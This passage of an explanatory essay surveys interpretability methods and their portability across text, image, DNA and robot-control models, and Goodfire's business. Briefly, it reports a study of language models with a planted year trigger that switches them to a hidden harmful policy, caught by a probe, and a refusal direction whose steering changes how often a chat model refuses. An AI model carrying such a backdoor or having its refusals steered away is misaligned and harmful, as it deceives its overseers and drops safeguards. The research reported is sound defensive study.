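# Model-agnostic interpretability across text, vision, genomic and robot-control models

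## The four kinds of model and the tools for looking inside them

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network has learned and how it computes its outputs. Developers design the training process, but training sets the network's weights, often billions of numbers, and nobody writes down what those numbers do. In mechanistic interpretability, one branch of the field, researchers record the values that pass through the network, look for structure in them, and change them to see what happens. Model-agnostic interpretability aims to do this with one set of tools on many kinds of model, including those that handle text, images, DNA or robot movements. The kind of data a model takes in or puts out is its modality.

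The reasons for looking inside a model vary with the modality. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites image models that identify elephants largely by the texture of their hide, and fish by the fingers of the fisherman holding them. Neither habit is visible when the label is correct. In science, researchers hope to learn from the model. If a network predicts protein structure better than any tool people have designed, it may contain knowledge that biologists lack, and the same could be true of a network trained on DNA.

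### Layers, activations and positions

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one vector (a list of numbers) into another. An activation is the vector the network computes at one layer and one position for a given input. A position is one slot in the model's input or output sequence. In a text model it holds a token (a word piece); in other models it may hold an image patch, a DNA letter or a step of movement.

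Most current models are transformers, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer keeps one running vector at each position from the first layer to the last, and this running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds to it:

h (after the layer) = h (before the layer) + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "it" can pick up something from the noun earlier in the sentence. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the vector at any depth as the input vector plus everything that the attention and MLP modules have added so far. Their formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation. Because the vector is a sum, researchers can remove or swap a single contribution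 and watch the effect.

The MLP multiplies the running vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple function to each entry, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the original length. Each entry of the longer vector is a neuron. In the original transformer the function was ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Because ReLU acts on one entry at a time, each neuron has a distinct role in the computation. The residual stream has no such entry-by-entry step. If you rotate all its vectors and adjust the matrices around it to match, the network's outputs stay the same (normalisation aside), so there is no particular reason to expect the 37th number in the stream to mean anything by itself.

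### Four running examples

Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024, is an example of a text model. Its input is a string of word pieces, and its output is a probability for each of roughly 128,000 possible next pieces. It has 8 billion parameters, or weights, 32 layers, and 4,096 numbers per position in the residual stream. A prompt of 100 word pieces produces 3,200 activations in the stream, one for each layer and position, or about 13 million numbers in total. The model is small and no longer new, but its weights are public.

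The image example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for pictures and one for captions, trained to produce similar vectors for a picture and its caption. The picture network can be a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch much as a text model treats a word piece. In one common version, the picture network has around 300 million parameters and divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 patches, plus one position that summarizes the whole image. It outputs a single vector for the image rather than predicting a next word.

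InceptionV1, an older image model, comes up often because much early interpretability work used it. Google researchers built it in 2014 to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It is a convolutional network, meaning it slides small pattern detectors across the picture. It has fewer than ten million parameters and no residual stream.

Evo 2 is a genomic language model, meaning a model trained to predict DNA sequence. It takes in a string of DNA letters, one token per letter, and outputs probabilities for the next letter. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports training on 9 trillion base pairs from all domains of life; its preprint gives 9.3 trillion, along with two model sizes, 7 and 40 billion parameters, and a window of a million letters. The review *Foundation models in plant molecular biology* describes an architecture that mixes a transformer's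 attention with convolution, which combines positions according to how far apart they are. Because Evo 2 predicts the next letter, it can also write DNA without further training, as *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* points out.

The robot example is a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. OpenVLA, a public model from 2024 with about 7 billion parameters, takes one image and a sentence such as "put the carrot in the bowl". It outputs seven numbers: three for shifting the robot's hand, three for turning it and one for the gripper. It picks each number from 256 preset values, so each movement is seven tokens. Its core is Meta's language model Llama 2, with image encoders attached. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which has roughly 3 billion parameters, instead starts from random numbers and refines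 them over several passes into a short run of smooth movements. One complete attempt at a task by either model is called a rollout.

### Neurons, features and superposition

Early researchers looked for neurons that each stood for one concept. They found some, but many other neurons respond to several things with no evident connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In the small text model that the paper studies, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

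For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and an input gives the activation (1.2, 1.6). This equals 2 × (0.6, 0.8), and (0.6, 0.8) has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the activation has strength 2 along a single direction. A direction in activation space that is taken to stand for one concept is called a feature. Someone reading neuron by neuron would look for two concepts instead, because both neurons are active. Now suppose another concept has the direction (1, 0). An input containing only this second concept, at strength 1.2, gives the activation (1.2, 0). The first neuron's value is 1.2 in both cases, so you can't distinguish the two concepts from that value alone.

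Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store many more concepts than they have neurons by giving unrelated concepts overlapping directions. Two neurons have room for only two directions at right angles, so any third must overlap with at least one of them. Thousands of neurons have room for a very large number of directions that are nearly at right angles, and the overlap does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once.

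Superposition remains a hypothesis, though, and a neuron that responds to several things does not prove it. Bricken and colleagues found such neurons even after forcing a network to keep only one neuron active at a time, which rules superposition out. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network gets A right and must guess among three options the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two options, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that responds to two features.

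### Five operations

The search for features that people can recognise in deep networks started largely with image models. Zeiler and Fergus showed in 2014 that early layers detect edges and deeper layers detect more complex patterns, and a series of articles in the journal *Distill* continued the search from 2017. The five operations below were developed mainly on language models. Barez and colleagues trace the probe to research on language, and by mid-2024 researchers were running sparse autoencoders on language models with billions of parameters.

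A probe is a simple classifier, trained with labels, that detects a property from activations. Researchers collect activations from inputs with and without the property, then fit a formula, "weights times activation, plus a constant", that separates the two groups. For Evo 2, the labels can come from biologists' existing annotations of DNA, such as "exon", which marks a part of a gene that stays in the final RNA message. A method that takes less compute subtracts one group's average activation from the other's and uses the difference as a direction. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example with three neurons whose average activations are (0.8, 0, 0.35) when the subject is cats. A new activation that points in roughly the same direction probably relates to cats too.

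A simple probe can work very well. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on language models with a planted trigger: the models behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and followed a hidden, harmful policy when it gave 2024. The researchers built a direction from pairs of prompts unrelated to the trigger, such as a question about doing something dangerous with the answer "yes" or "no". That direction separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers thought the two groups lay so far apart that many directions would have worked. A successful probe shows that a property can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it. A powerful enough probe can even fit noise, so Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 also training the probe on random labels and subtracting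 its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues, slightly simplified, it has an encoding step, a decoding step and a loss:

Encode: f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

Decode: x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

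Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ), averaged over many activations

Here x is the activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, f₁ to fₘ are the strengths of the m features, and d₁ to dₘ are their directions, each of length one. Training sets the directions, the encoder matrix E and the offsets b and c. The first part of the loss measures reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the strengths, which drives most of them to zero, and the researcher chooses λ to set the balance between the two. If the directions had no fixed length, training could make every strength tiny and every direction long, which would give the same reconstruction with almost no penalty. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer text model with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

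In the two-neuron layer from earlier, suppose the dictionary holds three directions, (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the offsets are zero. The first feature alone can reconstruct the activation (1.2, 1.6) perfectly at strength 2, and so can the other two together at strengths 1.2 and 1.6, which add up to 2.8. The penalty is 2λ for the first reconstruction and 2.8λ for the second, so the loss is lower with the single feature. The penalty also lowers that feature's strength. With only that feature active at strength s, the loss is (2 − s)² + λs, which is smallest at s = 2 − λ/2. For λ = 0.2, the SAE would give a strength of 1.9 instead of 2.

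*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) lists several designs that avoid this shrinkage. The simplest, the top-k SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each activation. With k = 1 and an encoder that multiplies the activation by each of the three directions, the candidate strengths are 2, 1.2 and 1.6, so the SAE keeps the 2 and sets the others to zero. For real language models, k is commonly between 32 and 150. The resulting features are numbered but not named. Training a dictionary takes a lot of computing, but ready-made ones exist for some public text models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma 2. Researchers disagree about whether neurons need this treatment at all.

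The logit lens reads a middle layer by passing its activation through the model's final output matrix. In a text model, that matrix turns the last activation into a score for every word piece, so applying it early approximates the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. Barez and colleagues illustrate it with a twelve-layer model and the sequence A B C A B, where the natural continuation is C. With the lens, C might enter the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and rank first by the last layer. The method takes one matrix multiplication and no training, but the scores can mislead because a middle layer may not store information in the same form as the last layer.

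Activation patching means copying an activation from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Say a text model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and the same sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome". A researcher runs both prompts, then replaces the activation at one layer and position of the Eiffel Tower run with the corresponding activation from the Colosseum run. The rest of the computation proceeds as usual. The effect is the normal run's score minus the patched run's score, where the score might be how far "Paris" leads "Rome". If the lead falls from 4 to 1, the effect is 3, and that activation carried much of the difference between the landmarks. If nothing changes, the information may have been elsewhere, or the network may hold a second copy. Some researchers paste in zeros or an average activation instead. Unlike a probe, patching gives evidence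 about cause, but it requires a new run of the model for every place tested.

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. The usual method replaces an activation x with x + αv, where v is a chosen direction and α sets the size of the change, and leaves the weights unchanged. The direction can come from a probe, an SAE feature or a difference between average activations. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues took a chat model's average activation on requests it refuses, subtracted its average on matched requests it answers, and found that moving activations along the resulting direction strongly changed how often the model refused. Such a result shows that the direction can influence the behaviour, but not that the network normally uses it to produce that behaviour.

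An SAE's reconstruction of an activation is never exact, which matters when a researcher edits a feature. If the activation in the toy layer is (1.3, 1.5), the top-1 SAE gives strength 1.98 and the reconstruction (1.188, 1.584), leaving a remainder of (0.112, −0.084). A researcher who raises the strength to 5 and replaces the activation with the new reconstruction, (3, 4), also deletes whatever the remainder held. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change, 3.02 × (0.6, 0.8), to the original activation, which gives (3.112, 3.916) and keeps the remainder.

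## What "model-agnostic" means, and the argument for one toolkit

Probes, sparse autoencoders and activation patching all work on lists of numbers, and their formulas don't refer to words. That gives researchers some reason to hope that methods used on language models will work on other networks too. Goodfire, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, has built a business on this hope, and in April 2025 it described its platform, Ember, as "universal" and "model-agnostic". But people in the field use "model-agnostic" in at least five ways, and a tool can meet one definition without meeting the rest.

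### Five meanings of the term

In its oldest sense, "model-agnostic" describes methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin used the word in the name of their 2016 method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME takes one input, makes many copies of it with some parts missing, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights show which parts mattered. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, divides the output among the parts using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players.

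Suppose a model scores how likely a stretch of DNA is to switch on a gene, and the stretch contains two short patterns, A and B. The score is 0.1 when both are scrambled, 0.3 with only A intact, 0.2 with only B intact, and 0.9 with both intact. Restoring A raises the score by 0.2 if A is restored first and by 0.7 if it is restored after B, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. Restoring B raises the score by 0.1 or 0.6, so its value is 0.35. The two values add up to 0.8, the whole gap between 0.1 and 0.9. Two parts take four runs of the model, but twenty parts would take 2²⁰, over a million, so SHAP usually estimates the values from a sample.

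An output-only method like this can reveal that an image model recognises fish by the fisherman's fingers, because covering the fingers lowers the score. It can't show how the network computes the score, and two networks that always give the same outputs will get the same explanation, however differently they work inside. The method also depends on the modality more than "model-agnostic" suggests, because the user has to decide what counts as a part and what to replace it with. You can grey out a region of a photograph or drop a word from a sentence. DNA has no blank letter, and deleting one shifts all the letters after it, so you have to substitute another letter, which may have its own effect. With a robot, the method explains one movement at a time, but a rollout has many movements, and each one changes the next camera image.

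"Model-agnostic" can also describe software that attaches to any architecture. PyTorch, the framework most researchers use to build networks, has hooks, which are functions that run whenever a chosen layer finishes and can copy or overwrite its output. Hooks work on both InceptionV1 and Llama-3.1-8B, whereas a library that requires a residual stream will fail on InceptionV1, which doesn't have one. But researchers still have to decide how to use the output. A hook on one middle layer of InceptionV1 returns 512 numbers for each of 14 × 14 places in the image, and the researcher must choose whether to treat these as 196 activations or average them into one.

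An algorithm can be model-agnostic in the sense that it runs on activations from any model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), for example, runs on Evo 2 in the same way as on a text model, but that doesn't guarantee that its features mean anything. Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on Evo 2 and finds a feature that responds strongly to 300 stretches of DNA from several bacteria. The SAE reconstructs the activations accurately with few active features, which is all its loss measures. But none of the 300 stretches matches an existing annotation, and nobody can see what they have in common. The feature may reflect undescribed biology, an error in the sequencing data, or just a direction that happened to help the reconstruction. The loss doesn't distinguish between these because it includes no biological information.

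Some evidence supports this worry. In 2025 Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, and the features scored about as interpretable on an automated test as those from trained transformers. Running without errors and producing plausible features is therefore weak evidence that a portable algorithm works on a new model.

A much stronger claim is that different models share the features themselves. In an August 2026 interview summarised in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, said that basically every large language model contains the wheel on which psychologists arrange emotions by how pleasant and how intense they are. Even if he's right, those are all language models, and there is no obvious reason for Evo 2 to have a wheel of emotions. Features with the same name may also be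 different things. For example, an "exon" feature could respond to sentences about exons in Llama-3.1-8B and to exons themselves in Evo 2. Researchers often test for shared features by running two models on the same inputs and checking whether the features respond together. That's hard to do here, because neither English sentences nor genomes are a natural input for both models.

Finally, a company can sell one product for every kind of model. Balsam expects that product to contain quite different methods, because he forecasts that no single tool will win. For the residual stream he favours something like a block-sparse featurizer, a relative of the SAE that gives each feature several numbers instead of one. He thinks MLPs are already fairly easy to read, and for attention he expects researchers to use parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights rather than its activations.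 The product would therefore rely on at least three methods even within a single transformer.

### The argument in five premises

Goodfire's public statements contain the pieces of an argument for one toolkit. Put in order, the premises are:

1. Every neural network exposes activations.
2. These activations have similar structure, whatever data the network handles.
3. The same algorithms recover that structure.
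4. People in each field can name the result and act on it.
5. Customers in several fields will pay for the shared machinery.

A network computes its output through intermediate numbers, called activations, which anyone who holds the weights can record. The practical difficulty is their volume. Storing as many activations as Bricken and colleagues used, but from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B at two bytes per number, would take about 65 terabytes. Goodfire has worked on this problem, and Balsam said the company had repeated one of its studies on models as large as Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Access is also limited. A hospital that rents a closed model gets the model's answers but no activations, so the premise that activations can be read holds only for people who have the weights or permission to work with them.

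The premise about similar structure is bolder. In *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, the announcement of its latest funding round, Goodfire claims that there is "deep, intricate structure inside of models wherever we look". One reason to expect this is that superposition, if real, could occur in a network trained on genomes as well as in one trained on text, since nothing in the hypothesis is specific to language. Another, which Balsam gives, is that a model trained to predict data should learn something about the process that produced the data. Genomes drift apart after species split, so learning the tree of life would help a model predict genomes. Goodfire claims to have found such a tree in Evo 2, as a curved shape in the activations, and lists the finding in its *Life Sciences*. Balsam also said that the company had recovered the periodic table from chemistry models trained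 on raw data.

"Similar structure" could mean only that a simple probe can find concepts in the activations and that few concepts are active at a time. It could also mean that concepts form the same kinds of shapes in every network. Balsam's examples, a wheel of emotions, a tree of species and a periodic table, don't resemble each other much. Scientists already knew all three, which made them easy to recognise, and a company has an obvious reason to publicise the searches that worked. I would take the examples as good evidence that structure exists in several kinds of network, but weak evidence that the tools would find a structure nobody was expecting.

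Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, offered a different kind of support in an October 2026 essay about neurons in image and language models. He argued that a well-known image-model neuron, which responds to both animal faces and the fronts of cars, detects pointed shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. In 2023, while at OpenAI, Cammarata interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. If so, image and language networks both have individual neurons that people can interpret, and researchers could look for the same kind of unit in either.

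Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worries that knowing some of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture, since the neuron may play a different role in combination with others. Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, a newer language model, have one main job. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, welcomes the work but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. The essay concerns image and language models, so it doesn't settle anything about DNA or robot control.

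*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) is the best independent source for the premise that the same algorithms recover the structure. It covers models that combine images and text, including CLIP, chat models that accept pictures, and image generators. It reviews seven groups of methods from language-model research, among them probes, the logit lens, steering vectors and SAEs, and finds that researchers have used all seven on such models. They have trained SAEs on CLIP and on Whisper, which transcribes speech. Mark Bissell and Myra Deng of Goodfire went further in an early 2026 podcast. According to Podverse's summary, the same tooling "generalizes cleanly" from language models to genomics, medical imaging and models that predict video.

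The same podcast also covered a problem with this premise. SAE features sometimes do worse than simple classifiers trained directly on activations at tasks such as detecting hallucinations or private data. The survey also reports that SAEs fall short of supervised methods for controlling models. But supervised methods need labels, which are specific to a field, while an SAE can be applied to a new kind of model immediately. A probe for heart disease in an ultrasound model needs cardiologists to label recordings first, and neither their labels nor the resulting probe would help a robotics company. If the portable method is the weaker one, much of the toolkit's accuracy will depend on labels from customers in each field.

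Goodfire supports the premise about naming and acting mainly with examples. Its home page, *Understand and debug your AI model*, lists the company's own claims from several fields: features in Evo 2 that match known biological concepts, clinically meaningful features in a heart-ultrasound model, about 30% more viable candidate materials from a generator, and 58% fewer hallucinations in a language model. The company also reports tracing a robot's unstable behaviour to "brittle internal features", but gives no figure and doesn't name the robotics team.

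The examples involve different kinds of action. For the materials generator, Goodfire fed signals from inside the model back into the generation process. With Evo 2, researchers matched features to known biology. In a project with Prima Mente, Goodfire studied a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from blood samples and found that it relied mostly on the lengths of DNA fragments. The researchers then built a simple classifier around that finding and tested it on a separate group of patients. Biologists could already measure fragment length, so they could name the result and check it, which they would not be able to do with the 300 unexplained stretches of DNA in the earlier example.

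The premise about naming may be less essential than it looks. Goodfire offers a "health check" for models, which looks for problems such as undertraining and feature collapse, where activations for very different inputs crowd into a few directions. An engineer could measure that crowding in a robot policy without knowing what any of the directions stand for. A toolkit that only ran such checks would be useful in every field, although a biologist would learn nothing about biology from it.

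### Whether each field needs its own methods

Some researchers expect different kinds of model to need different methods. The survey's overall conclusion is milder, but it contains evidence for this view. Part of the evidence comes from causal tracing, a relative of activation patching in which researchers intervene on one component after another to find those that a task depends on. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used it on language models and found that MLPs in the middle layers were crucial for recalling facts. In 2023, Basu and colleagues applied it to diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise in many small steps. They found that concepts such as artistic style were distributed across the layers of the network that removes the noise. They could localize these concepts only in the text encoder, the separate network that reads the prompt.

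In this case the algorithm carried over, but an engineer who had learned from language models to edit the middle MLPs would have looked in the wrong place. Probes show a similar pattern. In language models the upper layers mostly hold abstract meaning, but several studies of image-and-text models found that the middle layers better captured how the picture and the words relate. The upper layers of those models often emphasised local details or favoured the text. So a portable algorithm may still need a new search in every kind of model, and that search often takes the most effort.

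Some useful methods also depend on parts that only certain models have. TextSpan, Gandelsman and colleagues' method for CLIP, labels an attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) by finding the text descriptions that account for most of the variation in the head's output. It relies on CLIP's caption network, which InceptionV1 and Evo 2 lack, so it can't label anything in them unless someone first builds a link to text. In many image generators, the developing picture takes in information from the prompt through cross-attention layers. Researchers have found that particular cross-attention layers hold artistic style, but Llama-3.1-8B has no layers of this kind.

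The survey concludes that methods from language models extend to image-and-text models "with moderate adjustments", particularly when the model treats visual and textual inputs in similar ways. But it also finds that some problems need dedicated methods, such as explaining a vector that represents part of an image in terms people understand. The text labels researchers have attached to such vectors so far mostly cover simple concepts like colour and location. The survey also notes that language models can be steered without further training, while researchers working on image-and-text models still mostly rely on additional training.

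I find the middle position most convincing, but its condition about similar inputs matters a lot. OpenVLA meets the condition well, because image patches enter its Llama 2 core as positions alongside the words, and its movements come out as tokens. π0.5 is further away, since it refines its movements from random numbers, much as a diffusion model refines a picture. Evo 2 predicts the next token, as a text model does, but nobody can look at a page of its input and say what it is about. The survey covers neither DNA nor robot control, so "moderate adjustments" is an extrapolation for two of the four kinds of model.

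### Who pays for one toolkit

Goodfire's history bears on the premise that customers in several fields will pay. In April 2025 the company announced, in SV Daily, that it had raised $50 million in a round led by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, with the AI developer Anthropic among the other investors. At that point "universal" described the company's goal more than what a customer could use. Ember mostly gave access to the internals of Meta's Llama text models. Outside language, Goodfire had worked on Evo 2 with the Arc Institute, the research organisation behind that model, but research previews on images and scientific models were still only planned.

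SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, in a round led by B Capital. The company now called its platform a "model design environment", mainly for shaping the behaviour of models and extracting scientific knowledge from them. It named the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft among its partners. Investors had clearly accepted some version of the argument, but the valuation reflects their expectations, not what customers have paid. Goodfire also wrote that it was taking on only "a few select design partners", which sounds more like a research consultancy than a product anyone can use.

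Silico came next, and by April 2026 Goodfire was offering access on request through its product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, which claims that Silico "works across all types of AI models". According to AI Engineer's *Goodfire*, a company profile from August 2026, Silico is an AI agent that takes a research goal from a user, plans experiments, runs them on a computer cluster and returns the results. Its tools include probes, SAEs, causal analysis and data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to its training examples. The profile lists language models, life sciences, robotics and vision as applications. Verdantix, a research firm, describes a downloadable macOS version for individual researchers and an enterprise version that runs on a customer's own infrastructure.

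The claim about "all types of AI models" is easier to defend for an agent than for a single algorithm, because an agent can try a probe on one model and an SAE on the next. Balsam listed four things he thinks customers get from Silico that they wouldn't get from an ordinary coding agent: infrastructure for very large models, research judgement that Goodfire's staff have written into the agent's prompts and skills, an interface for tracing how each result came about, and the ability to stay on track over long experiments. None of these depends on different networks having similar internal structure. If their structures turned out not to be similar, Silico could still be a good product, but its users would have to do more work for each new kind of model.

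Silico costs $1,000 a month per seat, which gives some idea of what the shared machinery is worth. Balsam said that this buys enough computing credit for five to ten autonomous experiments a week, or roughly $23 to $46 per experiment. He also said that Goodfire was not making significant money on individual subscriptions. Its custom research projects, which Goodfire staffs with its own engineers, can cost seven figures, according to the host of The Cognitive Revolution. A customer who spends $1 million on such a project pays as much as 83 Silico seats bring in over a year. So far, some of the best evidence that customers will pay comes from skilled people's work on one customer's model, the part of the business that is hardest to share between fields.

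Goodfire presents the same offer differently to different customers. Its home page describes "remarkable mathematical structure and geometry" inside neural networks. The life-sciences page has the same sentence with "biological" in place of "mathematical", then lists projects with the Mayo Clinic, Prima Mente and the Arc Institute. These projects used different methods. For the Arc Institute, Goodfire broke Evo 2's activations down into features, while for the Mayo Clinic it used Evo 2's internal representations to predict which genetic variants cause disease. A biologist reading that page may not care much whether the methods also work on robots.

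Developers of language models are also interested. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as one of four outside organisations that would evaluate its models from the inside. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's researchers will analyse OpenAI's models during training to help with debugging and alignment, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. At about the same time, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire.

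OpenAI and Goodfire didn't agree on an acquisition. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a summary of the report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, says Goodfire's leaders thought that staying independent and selling to several AI developers might be worth more in the long run. That plan relies on shared tools, but AI developers mostly want help with large language models, so it is more about serving many customers than many fields. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Cammarata's findings concern image and language models, so this interest doesn't show that OpenAI valued Goodfire's work on DNA or robots.

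Goodfire also competes with free tools. The SHAP library is open source, and so is Captum, a PyTorch library from Meta that includes versions of SHAP and LIME and works on several modalities. Amazon sells explanations based on SHAP through its cloud service SageMaker Clarify. These tools are model-agnostic in the older sense, or close to it. Free resources for examining activations tend to cover only one field. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope provides SAEs for the Gemma text models, and Neuronpedia lets people browse features from language models. Prisma covers vision and video, and InterPLM applies SAEs to protein models. Separate groups built these for the models they studied, so the split doesn't prove that the methods have to differ. Still, a customer who works on only one kind of model can get many of the algorithms for free, and would be paying Goodfire for the computing, the agent and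 the expertise.

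## Where to read: layers and positions in each kind of model

The argument for one toolkit starts from the fact that anyone who has a neural network's weights can record its activations. But there is little reason to expect a method that worked on the vector at layer 10, position 5 of a text model to work on the vector at the same layer and position of a robot policy, unless the two vectors play roughly similar roles. Whether they do depends on how each model divides up its input and in what order it processes the pieces.

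### Text: word pieces in order

Llama-3.1-8B processes word pieces from left to right. The activation at each position depends only on that piece and the ones before it. For example, "They walked to the bank of the river" and "They walked to the bank to ask for a loan" are identical up to "bank", so all 32 layers compute the same vectors at "bank" in both sentences. A probe has to read a later position, such as "river" or the end of the sentence, to distinguish the two meanings.

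Researchers often read the last position of a prompt because the model computes the next word there and can draw on everything before it. Choosing a layer is also fairly easy. All 32 layers have the same design and add to the same stream of 4,096 numbers, so a researcher can train one probe per layer and keep the layer that does best on held-out examples. Each word piece the model writes adds one position and leaves the vectors at earlier positions unchanged, so a layer number and a position number are enough to identify any vector in the stream.

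### Images: patches, summary positions and denoising steps

CLIP's picture network is also a transformer with a residual stream. The common version has 24 layers and 257 positions (256 patches and one summary position), which makes 6,168 activations per picture. The network processes all the patches at once, so even in the first layer the activation at the top-left patch can contain information from the bottom-right one.

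This removes the problem with "bank", but a patch's vector may not describe that patch. In 2023 Darcet and colleagues found that in several vision transformers, including a version of CLIP, a small share of patches, mostly in plain background, had unusually large activations. Their vectors held information about the whole picture and little about their own location. A map of which patches activate a feature could therefore highlight a piece of empty sky. Training the models with a few extra blank positions, which they could use as scratch space, removed the effect.

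CLIP computes its output from the summary position alone and discards the 256 patch vectors after the last layer. A hook will still return those vectors, but training never pushed the last layer to store anything useful in them. LLaVA, a chat model that accepts pictures, instead takes CLIP's patch vectors from the second-to-last layer, where they still affect the output.

In image generators that work by diffusion, the denoising step must be specified along with the layer and position, because the same network runs at every step. Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, commonly takes 50 steps and usually runs the network twice at each one, with and without the prompt, to strengthen the prompt's effect. With those settings, one layer and position produces 100 vectors for a single picture. The early steps mostly settle the layout and the later ones fill in detail, so a probe trained at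 step 5 may fail at step 45. In the original design, the number of positions also changes with depth. The network shrinks a 64 × 64 grid to 8 × 8 and then enlarges it again, so most positions in the outer layers have no single counterpart in the middle ones.

Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* that existing tools for tracing causes in language models could not be used on models that combine pictures and text without considerable architectural changes. They adapted one such tool to BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, and found that the later layers mattered causally at every position.

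### DNA: single letters and mixed layers

Evo 2 reads left to right like Llama, but each position holds one DNA letter. With only four possible letters, each carries at most 2 bits of information, compared with about 17 for a choice among 128,000 word pieces. The vector at each letter must therefore mostly encode the surrounding sequence. The regions biologists label also span many positions. A typical human exon is about 150 letters long, which gives 150 neighbouring vectors with the same label and similar contents. Splitting the letters at random puts parts of the same exon in both the training set and the test set, which inflates the probe's measured accuracy. Splitting by gene or by chromosome avoids this.

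At the first letter of an exon, the genomic language model Evo 2 has processed only that letter and the DNA before it. DNA's two strands run in opposite directions, so a researcher can also run the model on the other strand to get a second vector for the same place, with context from the other side. Nucleotide Transformer, another genomic language model, uses context from both sides at once, but each of its positions covers six letters, so an exon boundary can fall in the middle of one.

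How much DNA the researcher feeds in also matters. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, the model's preprint, describes a test on stop codons, the three-letter signals that end a protein. Most organisms use TAA, TAG and TGA, but in the genetic code of single-celled organisms called ciliates, only TGA is a stop. The Evo 2 team inserted stop codons into genes from species with different codes and measured the likelihood the model assigned to the altered sequences. Evo 2 distinguished the codes, but for the ciliate code it needed a window of 4,000 to 8,000 letters. Someone who cuts a ciliate genome into 1,000-letter pieces to save computing could record activations at a TAA that the model is treating as an ordinary stop.

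Evo 2's layers also differ from one another. Attention compares positions in pairs, and a million letters make about 500 billion pairs, so Evo 2's designers combined attention with three kinds of convolution, which work over short, medium and long distances. They report that the model trains up to three times as fast as an optimised transformer at 40 billion parameters and a million letters of context. In the 7-billion-parameter version, only five of the 32 layers use attention.

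All 32 layers still add to one running vector, so a probe or a sparse autoencoder can read that vector between any two layers. A tool that displays attention patterns, meaning which earlier positions a given position drew on, applies directly to only five of the layers. Researchers can sometimes derive an equivalent pattern for other kinds of layer, but the mathematics differs for each kind.

### Robot control: two networks and repeated passes

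OpenVLA is the robot model most like a text model. The camera picture fills 256 positions, and the words of the instruction follow. The model then generates seven movement tokens, one per forward pass, and each adds one position, as a new word would.

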